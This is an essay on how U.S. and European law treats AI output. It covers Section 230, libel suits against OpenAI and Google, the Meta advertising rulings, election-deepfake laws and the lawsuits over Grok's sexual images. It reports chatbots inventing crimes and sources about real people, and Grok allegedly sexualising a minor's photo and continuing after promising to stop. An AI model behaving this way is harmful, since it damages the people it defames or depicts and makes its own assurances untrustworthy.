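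Section 230 also exempts intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree about what that term includes. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limited it to federal rights in Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007). In Hepp v. Facebook (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, let a television newsreader sue under state right-of-publicity law after her photograph appeared in dating advertisements. The NO FAKES Act would classify its new right in a person's likeness as intellectual property for this purpose.

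Congress also exempted communications privacy laws, such as those on wiretapping, and in 2018 added an exception for certain sex trafficking claims and prosecutions. None of these exemptions covers libel or ordinary federal civil claims, so a classmate sued under the DEFIANCE Act for forwarding a picture could still raise Section 230 as a defense unless Congress amended that section too.

### Quotation, summary and invention

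Whether Section 230 protects AI companies depends mainly on whether a model's output is "information provided by another." Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that this depends on how the system produces its text. The plumber's case is an example.

Suppose a chatbot searches the web, finds a blog post stating that a man is a convicted burglar, and quotes it word for word. The blogger provided the information, so the operator is probably immune, as a search engine would be. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google search result had joined the end of one court case to O'Kroley's name from the next, so he seemed to have been involved in a case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit still ruled for Google, because all the words came from a third party's page.

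Exact quotation can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical site's list of things not to do. They think courts would be less willing to protect that answer because the system's selection reversed the page's meaning. Judging by O'Kroley, some courts might be more forgiving than Henderson and colleagues expect.

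Suppose the blog reported that police had questioned the plumber about a burglary and released him. If the chatbot paraphrases this accurately, the operator has a reasonable claim to immunity. If it answers that police charged him, the false and damaging part came from the model. When a system combines several sources in one answer, as many do, a judge would have to work out which source, if any, supplied the accusation.

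In the case that started the dispute, the model invents both the blog and the conviction. Law professor Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that the company is then at least partly responsible for creating the information, and that it materially contributed to the unlawfulness by turning text with no accusation into an accusation. Henderson and colleagues agree that the statute will not protect new content of this kind.

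How a company trains its model may also affect its immunity. Henderson and colleagues point out that the output looks more like the company's own speech when it pays contractors to write examples of good answers than when it relies on user ratings. Contractors' examples are usually the safer way to train a model, so the law could reward the less careful company. They also suggest that a website hosting someone else's model may be immune when the developer is not, and that software running entirely on a private computer may not be an "interactive computer service" at all. An open-weight developer might therefore have a weaker defence than the operator of a hosted model, although a small online feature could probably bring the software within the definition.

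### The case for immunity

Others argue that Section 230 does cover model output. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that language models fit the definition of an interactive computer service because they transform what users type or upload and draw on information that others have written. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, similarly argued in 2023 that output derived from other people's text should keep the protection. Courts have also long protected "neutral tools", meaning features that treat lawful and unlawful material alike. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that some courts do not hold a company responsible for output based on a user's input if its algorithm is "content neutral".

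The part of this argument that relies on the prompt is strong when the prompt contains the libel. If a user tells a chatbot to write a paragraph accusing a plumber of burglary, the accusation came from the user and the model supplied only the wording. This part of the argument is weak when the user asks whether the plumber is trustworthy, because nothing in the question is defamatory.

The fact that a model learned from other people's text is a weak argument for immunity when the model invents a conviction. No author in the training data said that the plumber was a burglar, so no other content provider made the accusation. Volokh compares the model to a person who builds an accusation by copying each word from a different web page, and who would be liable for the resulting sentence. He adds that Section 230 normally lets the victim sue the original speaker, at least in theory, whereas immunity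 for an invented libel would leave the victim with no one to sue.

The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, published an argument that immunity should fail when a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. The plumber would find that hard to prove, because only the developer can search the training data. He would need the court to order the developer to disclose that data, or to put the burden on the developer to show a source.

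At a panel that Hiroki summarised for the Future of Free Speech, a research centre, Miers warned that denying protection to every AI system could affect ordinary ranking, sorting and editing of users' posts. This is her most persuasive point and a good reason to distinguish between the tasks a model performs, but it does not show that a criminal conviction invented by a model is someone else's information. Courts can protect the use of AI to sort posts without protecting text that AI writes. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform could use AI to moderate content without losing its protection.

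### The Meta advertising cases

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithms that recommend content. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a mother sued after TikTok's feed showed her ten-year-old daughter a "Blackout Challenge" video and the girl died attempting it. The Third Circuit held that the tailored recommendation was TikTok's own expression, although another user had made the video, and revived claims that the trial court had dismissed. A court that accepted this reasoning could easily conclude that a chatbot's sentences are its operator's own expression. In Patterson v. Meta (2025), however, a New York appeals court held that Section 230 does protect recommendation algorithms, and warned that the opposite rule would create almost unlimited liability.

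On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco issued two rulings that came closer to generated content. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In Bouck v. Meta, people who had lost money sued over such advertisements. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one in which the television investor Kevin O'Leary seemed to promote a private group for stock tips. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, writing that the scammers had inspired the wording but "that language is still the creation of Meta".

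In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained that scammers had used their likenesses in false endorsements and that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements. Seeborg dismissed the claims because the scammers alone had chosen to impersonate the plaintiffs and the tools that spread the advertisements were neutral. The people who had lost money got past the same defence because their complaint alleged that Meta's software had generated the content, which the Suddeth complaint did not. A victim who cannot find out which tool made a fake will struggle to make that allegation.

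Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads Bouck as possibly meaning that the statute does not cover new material from a model, as opposed to material it copies verbatim. The ruling is the strongest judicial support so far for Volokh's view, but it is one trial judge's decision on untested allegations and, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter emphasise, does not bind other courts.

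The plaintiffs' success also lasted less than three months. In June, Seeborg dismissed Bouck under a federal law that bars certain state-law claims over misleading statements about securities. The plaintiffs had defeated Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, and that argument brought their case within the securities law. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. Securities law would not affect the plumber or the schoolgirl, but they too would have to prove every element of their claims after defeating the immunity defence.

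Applying Bouck to a fake nude also requires deciding what makes the picture unlawful. An operator could argue that the wrong is entirely the boy's, because he supplies the girl's photograph and the request, and knows that she did not consent. But the photograph he uploaded was not sexual. The model drew the nudity, and on Seeborg's reasoning the nudity is the operator's creation, even though the boy asked for it. An operator that markets a nudification tool has an even weaker defence under Roommates.com, because it encourages the unlawful use.

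### Why there is still no clear answer

According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), courts decided the early chatbot disputes under product liability, negligence and libel law, often without discussing Section 230. OpenAI won a Georgia libel case, Walters v. OpenAI, on ordinary libel principles. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still called the statute's application to generated output "an issue of first impression". The suits against xAI over Grok's images could settle the question, as Miller (2026) suggested in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. That summer, however, the parties to a proposed class action were still arguing about whether to pause the case and move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

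A procedural ruling may delay an answer from the higher courts. Meta had argued that a company should be able to appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. The Ninth Circuit (2026) disagreed in August, treating the statute as a defence against liability and not as a right to avoid a lawsuit. Under that rule, a company usually has to go through evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial before it can appeal. Critics think this removes much of the statute's value (for example, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, 2026). Small operators would be affected most, since they may have to settle weak claims they can't afford to fight.

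Companies also face a choice between defences. A company that seeks First Amendment protection for its model's output has reason to call that output its own expression, which undermines the Section 230 defence that the content came from someone else. Governments that deny the output is the company's speech risk strengthening that defence. In defending a state ban on nudification tools, the Minnesota Attorney General argued in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) that any free speech interest belonged to Grok's users and that xAI was "not engaging in speech". If a court agreed, xAI could quote the ruling when victims sued it. Speaking and creating content are not identical, though, because a company can be partly responsible for creating a picture without expressing anything through it.

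A company could be denied both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection. In Meta v. Bonta, a federal judge in California held in August 2026 that personalised feeds reflect users' preferences and are not the platforms' own speech. The ruling is on appeal. In an alert about it, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that features that add to users' content or generate something new might have neither protection.

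### Election deepfakes in Minnesota and California

State laws against sharing election deepfakes have raised the question of whether Section 230 overrides them. Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the result. X Corp. sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and conflicted with Section 230. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that Judge Laura Provinzino paused the constitutional claims because of a related appeal and let the Section 230 claim proceed.

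On 2 December 2025 the judge dismissed the Section 230 claim without deciding whether the statute overrides the Minnesota law. X lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because it had not shown that it was likely to break the law. It had presented itself as a company that leaves moderation largely to users and, in her words, "is agnostic about a user's motivation for disseminating the deepfake". MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted at the hearing that its filings did not show any intent to influence an election. A platform that stays neutral may therefore face little risk under such a law. The Section 230 question would arise more directly if Minnesota prosecuted someone for knowingly reposting another person's deepfake, since that defendant could cite Barrett.

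California's law required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Judge John Mendez ruled in August 2025 that it violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. By his reasoning, a state also could not impose the takedown duty that Ball suggested for platforms. Congress could impose one because it can limit the immunity it created.

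### Bills to exclude AI

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed service providers' immunity in civil and criminal cases where the conduct at issue involved the use or provision of generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Miers's concern applies to it, because its wording arguably covered platforms that use generative AI to edit or moderate users' posts. The bill referred only to providers, so people who repost would have kept their immunity.

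Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. This approach relies on the distinction in Lemmon v. Snap between design and publication, and does not address who authored the output. Neither proposal had become law as of Crowell & Moring's August 2026 review.

### Hosting rules in the EU and the UK

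European law gives host platforms a conditional immunity that resembles the bookshop rule. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material stored by a user if the host does not know about the material and acts quickly to remove it after learning of it. A sufficiently precise complaint can establish that knowledge. The host has no general duty to monitor what users post. In the plumber's case, a detailed complaint to the social network could therefore have legal consequences in France that it would not have in the United States.

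The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has narrowed even that protection where personal data is involved. Its Russmedia ruling of December 2025 concerned a classified advertisement in Romania that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that the site was responsible under data protection law and could not rely on the hosting immunity. It also held that the site had to check, before publishing such an advertisement, whether the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. Lawyers still debate how far the ruling extends to ordinary social networks.

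The UK kept a similar hosting rule after leaving the EU, and libel law in England and Wales also directs claimants towards the author. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a court generally cannot hear a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher unless suing one of them is not reasonably practicable. A website operator also has a defence for posts by users, but can lose it if the claimant cannot identify the poster and the operator fails to respond properly to a complaint.

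Neither system has an equivalent of the American immunity for individuals who repost, so the plumber's neighbours could be liable in London or Berlin under ordinary libel law. The hosting rules also cover only material that users supply. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued an injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams. The system had confused them with other companies and made connections that were not in any of the linked pages. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held the company directly liable.

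## Lawsuits against AI companies over false statements and fake images

Once the Munich court had decided that the summaries were Google's own content, it could order Google to stop. American plaintiffs who get past Section 230 still have to prove the four elements of libel, and judges developed the rules for each in cases about human authors. By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine libel claims over AI output in American courts (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Three of them have produced detailed rulings.

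### Three cases against OpenAI and Google

Mark Walters hosts a syndicated radio programme about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl was a journalist who also sat on the foundation's board. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but he kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary in which Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and faced allegations of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement. Riehl confirmed within about ninety minutes that the story was false.

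Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists her three grounds: a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had no evidence of fault, and he had suffered no damage.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had complained to Google for much longer. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's first chatbot, linked him to a white supremacist, and he posted about it on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee wrote to him the same day. Ten weeks later she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent two letters to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs that he says appeared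 in the weeks after those letters. They included claims that he had stalked an ex-wife, though he has no ex-wife, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. He alleges that Google's software invented all of the claims and their sources, and Google does not contend that any of the claims are true.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026.

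The third plaintiff, Jimmy Keene, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. In May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" allegedly saw AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not say this. The software had probably confused Keene with Hall. Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let him proceed over three of four statements. The excluded statement, that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", was close to the truth.

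Cason ruled on evidence that both sides had gathered over two years. Adams and Durkin had only the plaintiffs' allegations, which they had to assume were true. Starbuck and Keene have therefore won the right to look for evidence, but neither has proved anything yet.

### Who saw the statement

One reader is enough for publication, and in Walters only Riehl read the chatbot's statement. Someone libelled by a newspaper can point to its circulation, but a chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user, so the plaintiff may learn of them only if a user mentions one.

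Starbuck's evidence of a wider audience came from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI, when asked, answered that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to disbelieve the software about everything except this number. The objection is a good one as a matter of evidence, because chatbots do not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and a model that can invent a shooting can also invent a number. But a Delaware judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, which is a lower standard than the plausibility test in federal courts. Adams thought it possible that the software had tracked its users and counted correctly, and she inferred that some of them had received the 22 outputs. Two people had also approached Starbuck in person, one to ask whether the assault allegations were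 true and the other apparently convinced that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Adams warned that Starbuck might find publication hard to prove later.

Google hosts the model, so its logs, if it has kept them, should show who received the outputs. The logs could hurt Starbuck's case if only he and people acting for him received them, because American courts generally reject a libel claim when the plaintiff arranged the publication.

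Chatbots may also expose operators to more claims than a newspaper, which usually faces one claim for a whole print run. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) points out that publication happens each time a program answers a prompt. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, repeating a libel to a new audience can justify a new claim. If every answer counts separately, the time limit for suing, one year in many states, restarts with each answer. This would help the plumber if he learned of his invented conviction two years after the first customer read it.

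### Whether a reader would believe it

OpenAI won on the question of meaning because Riehl had reason to doubt ChatGPT's summary. He had used ChatGPT before and knew that it could give "flat-out fictional responses". It had replied that it could not open the link, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also warned him repeatedly about errors. Cason held that a reasonable user with that experience would not have taken the summary as fact without checking, and added that Riehl had not believed it.

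Walters had argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI, since it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He had a point in general, because someone who says "I may be wrong, but I heard he's a thief" can still be liable. UK Human Rights Blog maintains that AI companies can't use disclaimers to avoid American libel law. If they could, Eric Goldman's blog said in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, nobody would have any reason to bring such a case again.

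Google relied on the same defence in both of its cases. Neither judge would rule on it yet, because the complaints did not mention a disclaimer and the judges couldn't tell what readers had seen. Keene's lawyers said that their test searches had shown none. Durkin did explain, though, why Walters did not help Google. Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a document and watched it struggle. Someone who types a man's name and "net worth" into Google wants a fact, and Google describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". Google argued that the links let readers check the summary, but Durkin thought that a citation suggested the summary came from a source and needed no further research.

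If other judges agree, the same model could create more legal risk at the top of search results than in a chat window with many warnings. Adams held instead that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement.

The plumber is better placed than Walters on this element. His customer asked about him because she wanted to know, and she had no court document to check the answer against. His position may also improve as the software does, because people who use a chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time have good reason to believe it when it is wrong. In an article on Inforrm, the lawyer Nataly Tedone suggests that the reasoning in Walters will become harder to sustain as people come to rely on AI in their work.

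### Fault without an author

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. Cason disagreed, because that view would make a developer liable for every false answer however careful it had been, which would be strict liability. Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and that OpenAI had not done it. He offered no evidence of either, and he did not contest the testimony of OpenAI's expert that its efforts to reduce invented answers led the industry.

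Eric Goldman's blog called the lawsuit terrible and warned against drawing much from it, but the blog's criticism of the negligence standard is more widely useful. A judge who measures OpenAI against industry practice is using a standard that OpenAI largely sets, and a small operator without the same resources might fail a test that a market leader automatically passes. In a brief to the Georgia court, described in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic had urged the judge to ask instead whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the false statement. This is close to the design-defect test that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would apply to image generators.

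In a 2023 law review article, *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh had set out two ways a company could be at fault. In the first, someone tells the company that its software is producing a particular false accusation, and the company takes no reasonable steps to block it. The company is then knowingly or recklessly publishing a falsehood. The second is negligent design, which requires no complaint. Volokh suggested, for example, that software could check whether a quotation exists before showing it to the user. A developer that left out such an easy check might be negligent towards everybody its product libelled.

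Under the Supreme Court's decision in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), a private plaintiff suing over a statement on a matter of public concern can recover only proven losses if he shows only negligence. To get presumed or punitive damages, he must show actual malice.

### Can a company have actual malice towards someone its software libels?

Actual malice is a state of mind, and a model has no doubts about what it writes. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) about Starbuck's suit, Volokh therefore looked at what the company knew. For a large organisation, this is still too general, because under the precedents that Adams applied, the plaintiff must eventually show that the individuals responsible for the publication had that knowledge.

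A plaintiff can almost never prove that the operator seriously doubted a chatbot's answer before anyone complained about it. Suppose that a chatbot answers ten million questions a year about private individuals, and that one answer in 10,000 contains an invented crime. The operator can be practically certain that it will publish about 1,000 libels that year, but it does not know whom it will libel. The Supreme Court requires a public figure to prove serious doubt about the statement in question, and the chance that any single answer contains an invented crime is only 0.01%. On these figures, a public figure would lose every time. Walters, who had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to doubt the answer Riehl received, also lost.

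A complaint is evidence about one accusation against one person. It does not prove the accusation false, because a man who really was convicted can write the same letter, and American courts do not require publishers to believe a denial. Keene's notice is unusually strong because Google allegedly agreed with him. Starbuck's letters may prove weaker. Neither side had shown them to the judge, who allowed the claim because they might have identified the same 22 statements. A letter about an invented sexual assault would not obviously warn anyone that the software would also invent a shooting.

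Google argued that a letter to its lawyers was not notice to the people who controlled the software. If judges accepted this without qualification, a company could avoid notice by not passing such letters on. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing the output, particularly since running such a product is a team effort.

It is harder to say what a company must do once it knows its model is making false statements about someone. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Fortune that stopping a model from inventing harmful statements is "an honestly difficult problem". He was discussing an earlier suit in which Starbuck accused Meta of failing to fix its chatbot's false claims about him. Meta had tried, but Starbuck complained that the fixes had not worked. A company that tries and fails is at most negligent, while one that does nothing looks reckless.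 The false statements continue in both cases, so Starbuck and Keene need Google's internal records to show whether it tried to stop them.

Blocking a person's name is a crude remedy, but it does prevent the libel. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. Blocking a name also blocks everything true about that person and everybody else with the same name, so it would be useless for people with common names.

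Keene's amended complaint of 14 October 2026 focuses on what happened after Google knew of the errors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that an AI Overview on 15 June 2026, almost a year after his third complaint, again stated that he was serving a life sentence in North Carolina, and that one in late September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He argues that Google's failure to correct the errors for seventeen months amounts to actual malice. The life sentence claim better supports this argument because Google had already apologised for it, while the "kingpin" description is a new exaggeration of a real conviction. Google had not answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

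Starbuck also alleges that Google engineered its software to damage conservatives. His evidence is again the chatbot's output, which allegedly included an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams let the allegation stand because, without evidence about what the software can do, she could not rule out that this description of its design was correct. If true, the allegation would supply the missing human intention, but the output is poor evidence because the same model also generated claims about an ex-wife who does not exist. The letters support his case much better.

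### Proving damage

Walters admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. The judge held that this rebutted the usual presumption that a false accusation of crime damages a person's reputation. Walters could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

Starbuck's claim might have failed here too, because Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, applied, and Tennessee does not presume damage. But Adams found that Tennessee courts accept emotional distress as an injury. Starbuck says he fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack his family, and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. The first page of Keene's amended complaint puts his claim at $2.5 million or more, but a later passage appears to ask for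 $250 million.

John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, thought that proving damage would be the main obstacle for most private plaintiffs. In a review that Volokh reprinted in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he wrote that an applicant who can prove that an employer rejected her because of a chatbot's false answer has a strong claim. A man who hears from a friend that the chatbot libels him, but doesn't know who else has seen it, will struggle to win anything worthwhile. Disclaimers may not be a complete defence, but Goldberg expected them to make judges and juries doubt that the answer had caused a loss. He thought it more reasonable to fear that AI companies would face too little liability than to fear, as Volokh had, that they would face too much. He predicted that after a few expensive verdicts the industry would ask Congress for protection, as early internet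 companies had in 1995.

The plumber could be in the position of either of Goldberg's plaintiffs. If his customer reads the answer and hires someone else, he never finds out. If she posts a screenshot instead, he gains evidence of who read it and perhaps of who cancelled. Under ordinary libel rules, the company can also be responsible for repetition it should have foreseen. Sharing by individuals, whom Section 230 may protect, can therefore strengthen his case against the company.

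Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, comes closest to this position among the plaintiffs in *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026), a survey of the early cases. The company alleges that it lost contracts after a Google AI Overview wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. If it is a private plaintiff with provable losses, it avoids the two problems that defeated Walters. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft after Bing merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with almost the same name. His case went to arbitration because the terms of the Microsoft services he had used required it.

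The newest suits allege that chatbots distorted real events, a common complaint against newspapers too. Sergii Grybniak settled a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, after a court found that he had sold unregistered securities. The court made no finding of fraud. He is suing Google and X, alleging that their chatbots produced statements that a federal court had held him responsible for deception or fraud, and continued to do so after he complained.

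No American court had awarded damages for a chatbot's libel by October 2025, PPC Land noted, citing The Wall Street Journal. Meta did settle with Starbuck, engaging him as an adviser on political bias in its AI on undisclosed terms. Few victims could negotiate a similar settlement. A plumber with a small loss, for example, would have no public following to bargain with, and he would need an expert witness to contradict OpenAI's.

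### An injunction in Munich

The two Munich publishers did not need to argue about fault because they sought an injunction, which German courts can grant without proof that the defendant was careless. One source cited in Google's summaries was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the summaries, according to ASIS International (2026).

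Google relied on the rule that search engines are not directly liable for listing other people's pages unless they ignore notice of an obvious violation. It also argued that users know they should check what AI tells them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains why the court rejected the defence. A list of results points to what others have written, but the AI Overview evaluated those pages and summarised them in its own words, creating a new statement that the pages did not make. Google had produced and circulated that statement, so it was responsible from the start, even without a warning. The court also refused to make users responsible for mistrusting the summaries. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000.

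The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. If the ruling stands, it gives the plumber a quicker remedy in Germany than he has in the United States, where the First Amendment makes judges very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial. It would stop the sentence from appearing but would not compensate him for customers he had already lost.

English law does not require the claimant to prove fault, but under the Defamation Act 2013 he must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. According to Inforrm, Walters would probably have lost on that requirement in London too, because the only person who read the statement did not believe it.

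### Suits over Grok's pictures

Libel law is a poor fit for fake nudes, so people depicted in those made by Grok have sued on other grounds. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, sued his company xAI in a New York court in January 2026. She alleges that Grok produced sexualised images of her at users' request, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14, and that it made more after telling her it would stop. Her lawyers argue that Grok is an unreasonably dangerous product and a public nuisance.

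The chatbot's alleged promise to stop resembles the notices in the libel cases, since St. Clair had told it that she did not consent. Whether this counts as telling xAI is unsettled, and it is not obvious that it should, because no employee may have read the exchange. Still, an operator that lets its chatbot make promises on its behalf has a weak argument that the victim should have written to its legal department.

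Product defect is the more conventional of the two theories. The plaintiff need not prove what anyone at xAI believed, because the risk-utility test is about the design. X restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people in January 2026, after the scandal broke, which suggests that a safer design was available. To avoid discouraging companies from fixing their products, American evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using such a later change to prove that the original design was defective, but she may use it to show that the change was feasible if the company denies this. The obstacles that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues identified remain, especially the one over emotional harm.

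Section 230 could also block such a claim, as it did in Herrick v. Grindr (2019). A man sued the dating app, arguing that it was a defective product, after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send strangers to his home and workplace. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted. The man's lawyer now represents St. Clair, whose case differs in that Grok generated the pictures.

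Public nuisance is a less natural fit. It traditionally covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river, and a private person can sue only if she has suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. St. Clair can easily show that kind of harm. It is harder to show interference with a public right, since the right not to appear in a fake nude seems to belong to each person separately. Her lawyers can answer that women in general lose the ability to post a photograph safely. Courts have disagreed over whether the doctrine extends to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. The theory is attractive because a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it,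 which could mean ordering xAI to change how Grok works for everyone.

xAI's first response was procedural. It had St. Clair's case moved to a federal court and sued her in Texas, on the ground that X's terms of service obliged her to bring any claim there. The company took a similar line in the proposed class action in San José, Doe v. xAI. These clauses work only against people who accepted the terms. They would not bind a schoolgirl without an account whose classmate uploaded her picture, and a court might not enforce them against a child who had one. On the substance, Musk's answer was to blame the users.

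In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so a lawyer who would not take one victim's case for a small award may take thousands of cases together. Whether xAI left out reasonable safeguards is the same question for every victim. But consent, embarrassment and lost work differ from person to person, and xAI will probably argue that these differences make a single trial unfair.

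A claim against xAI has also reached the High Court in London, where Section 230 does not apply. English product liability legislation is of little help to claimants because it covers injury and damage to property. Data protection law is more promising in principle, because a recognisable photograph is personal data and the law allows compensation for distress without any financial loss. None of the three cases had come to trial by December 2026.

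### The company as publisher

Ball's 2024 scheme assumed that the publisher of harmful material would be a user of the software. In the cases against Google and xAI, the plaintiffs say the company is the publisher. Grok both drew the pictures and posted them, so a rule that makes only publishers liable would still cover xAI.

These cases also require courts to decide what the software should have done. Judge Cason could not find OpenAI negligent without a standard of care, and a jury in a defect case would have to compare Grok as it was with a version that had a filter. A regulator asks much the same questions, but a court depends on the plaintiff for evidence. Walters called no expert, so the court adopted OpenAI's untested account of good practice as the standard.

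Publisher liability and software regulation overlap most for hosted models. Google and xAI sent the words and pictures to readers from their own servers, so a court can call them publishers. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, their own computer produces the output, and the developer has communicated nothing to anyone about the person it defames. That person could still sue the developer over a defective design, but would have a libel claim only against whoever passed the statement on.

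## Cases against the people who make and share the material

When someone makes a fake nude on a private computer, the victim may have no company to sue for publishing it. She then depends on laws against the person who made or shared it, which for intimate deepfakes have mostly been criminal laws. The main federal statute in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025.

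### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Justice Department enforces the Act's criminal provisions against people who knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, or threaten to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the 48-hour removal duty on host platforms, which must also remove identical copies they know about.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists seven offences, which distinguish real intimate images from "digital forgeries" and adult victims from children. To convict someone of publishing a fake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to harm her or did so, that she did not consent to its publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. Publishing carries a maximum sentence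 of two years, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a fake of an adult carries up to 18 months.

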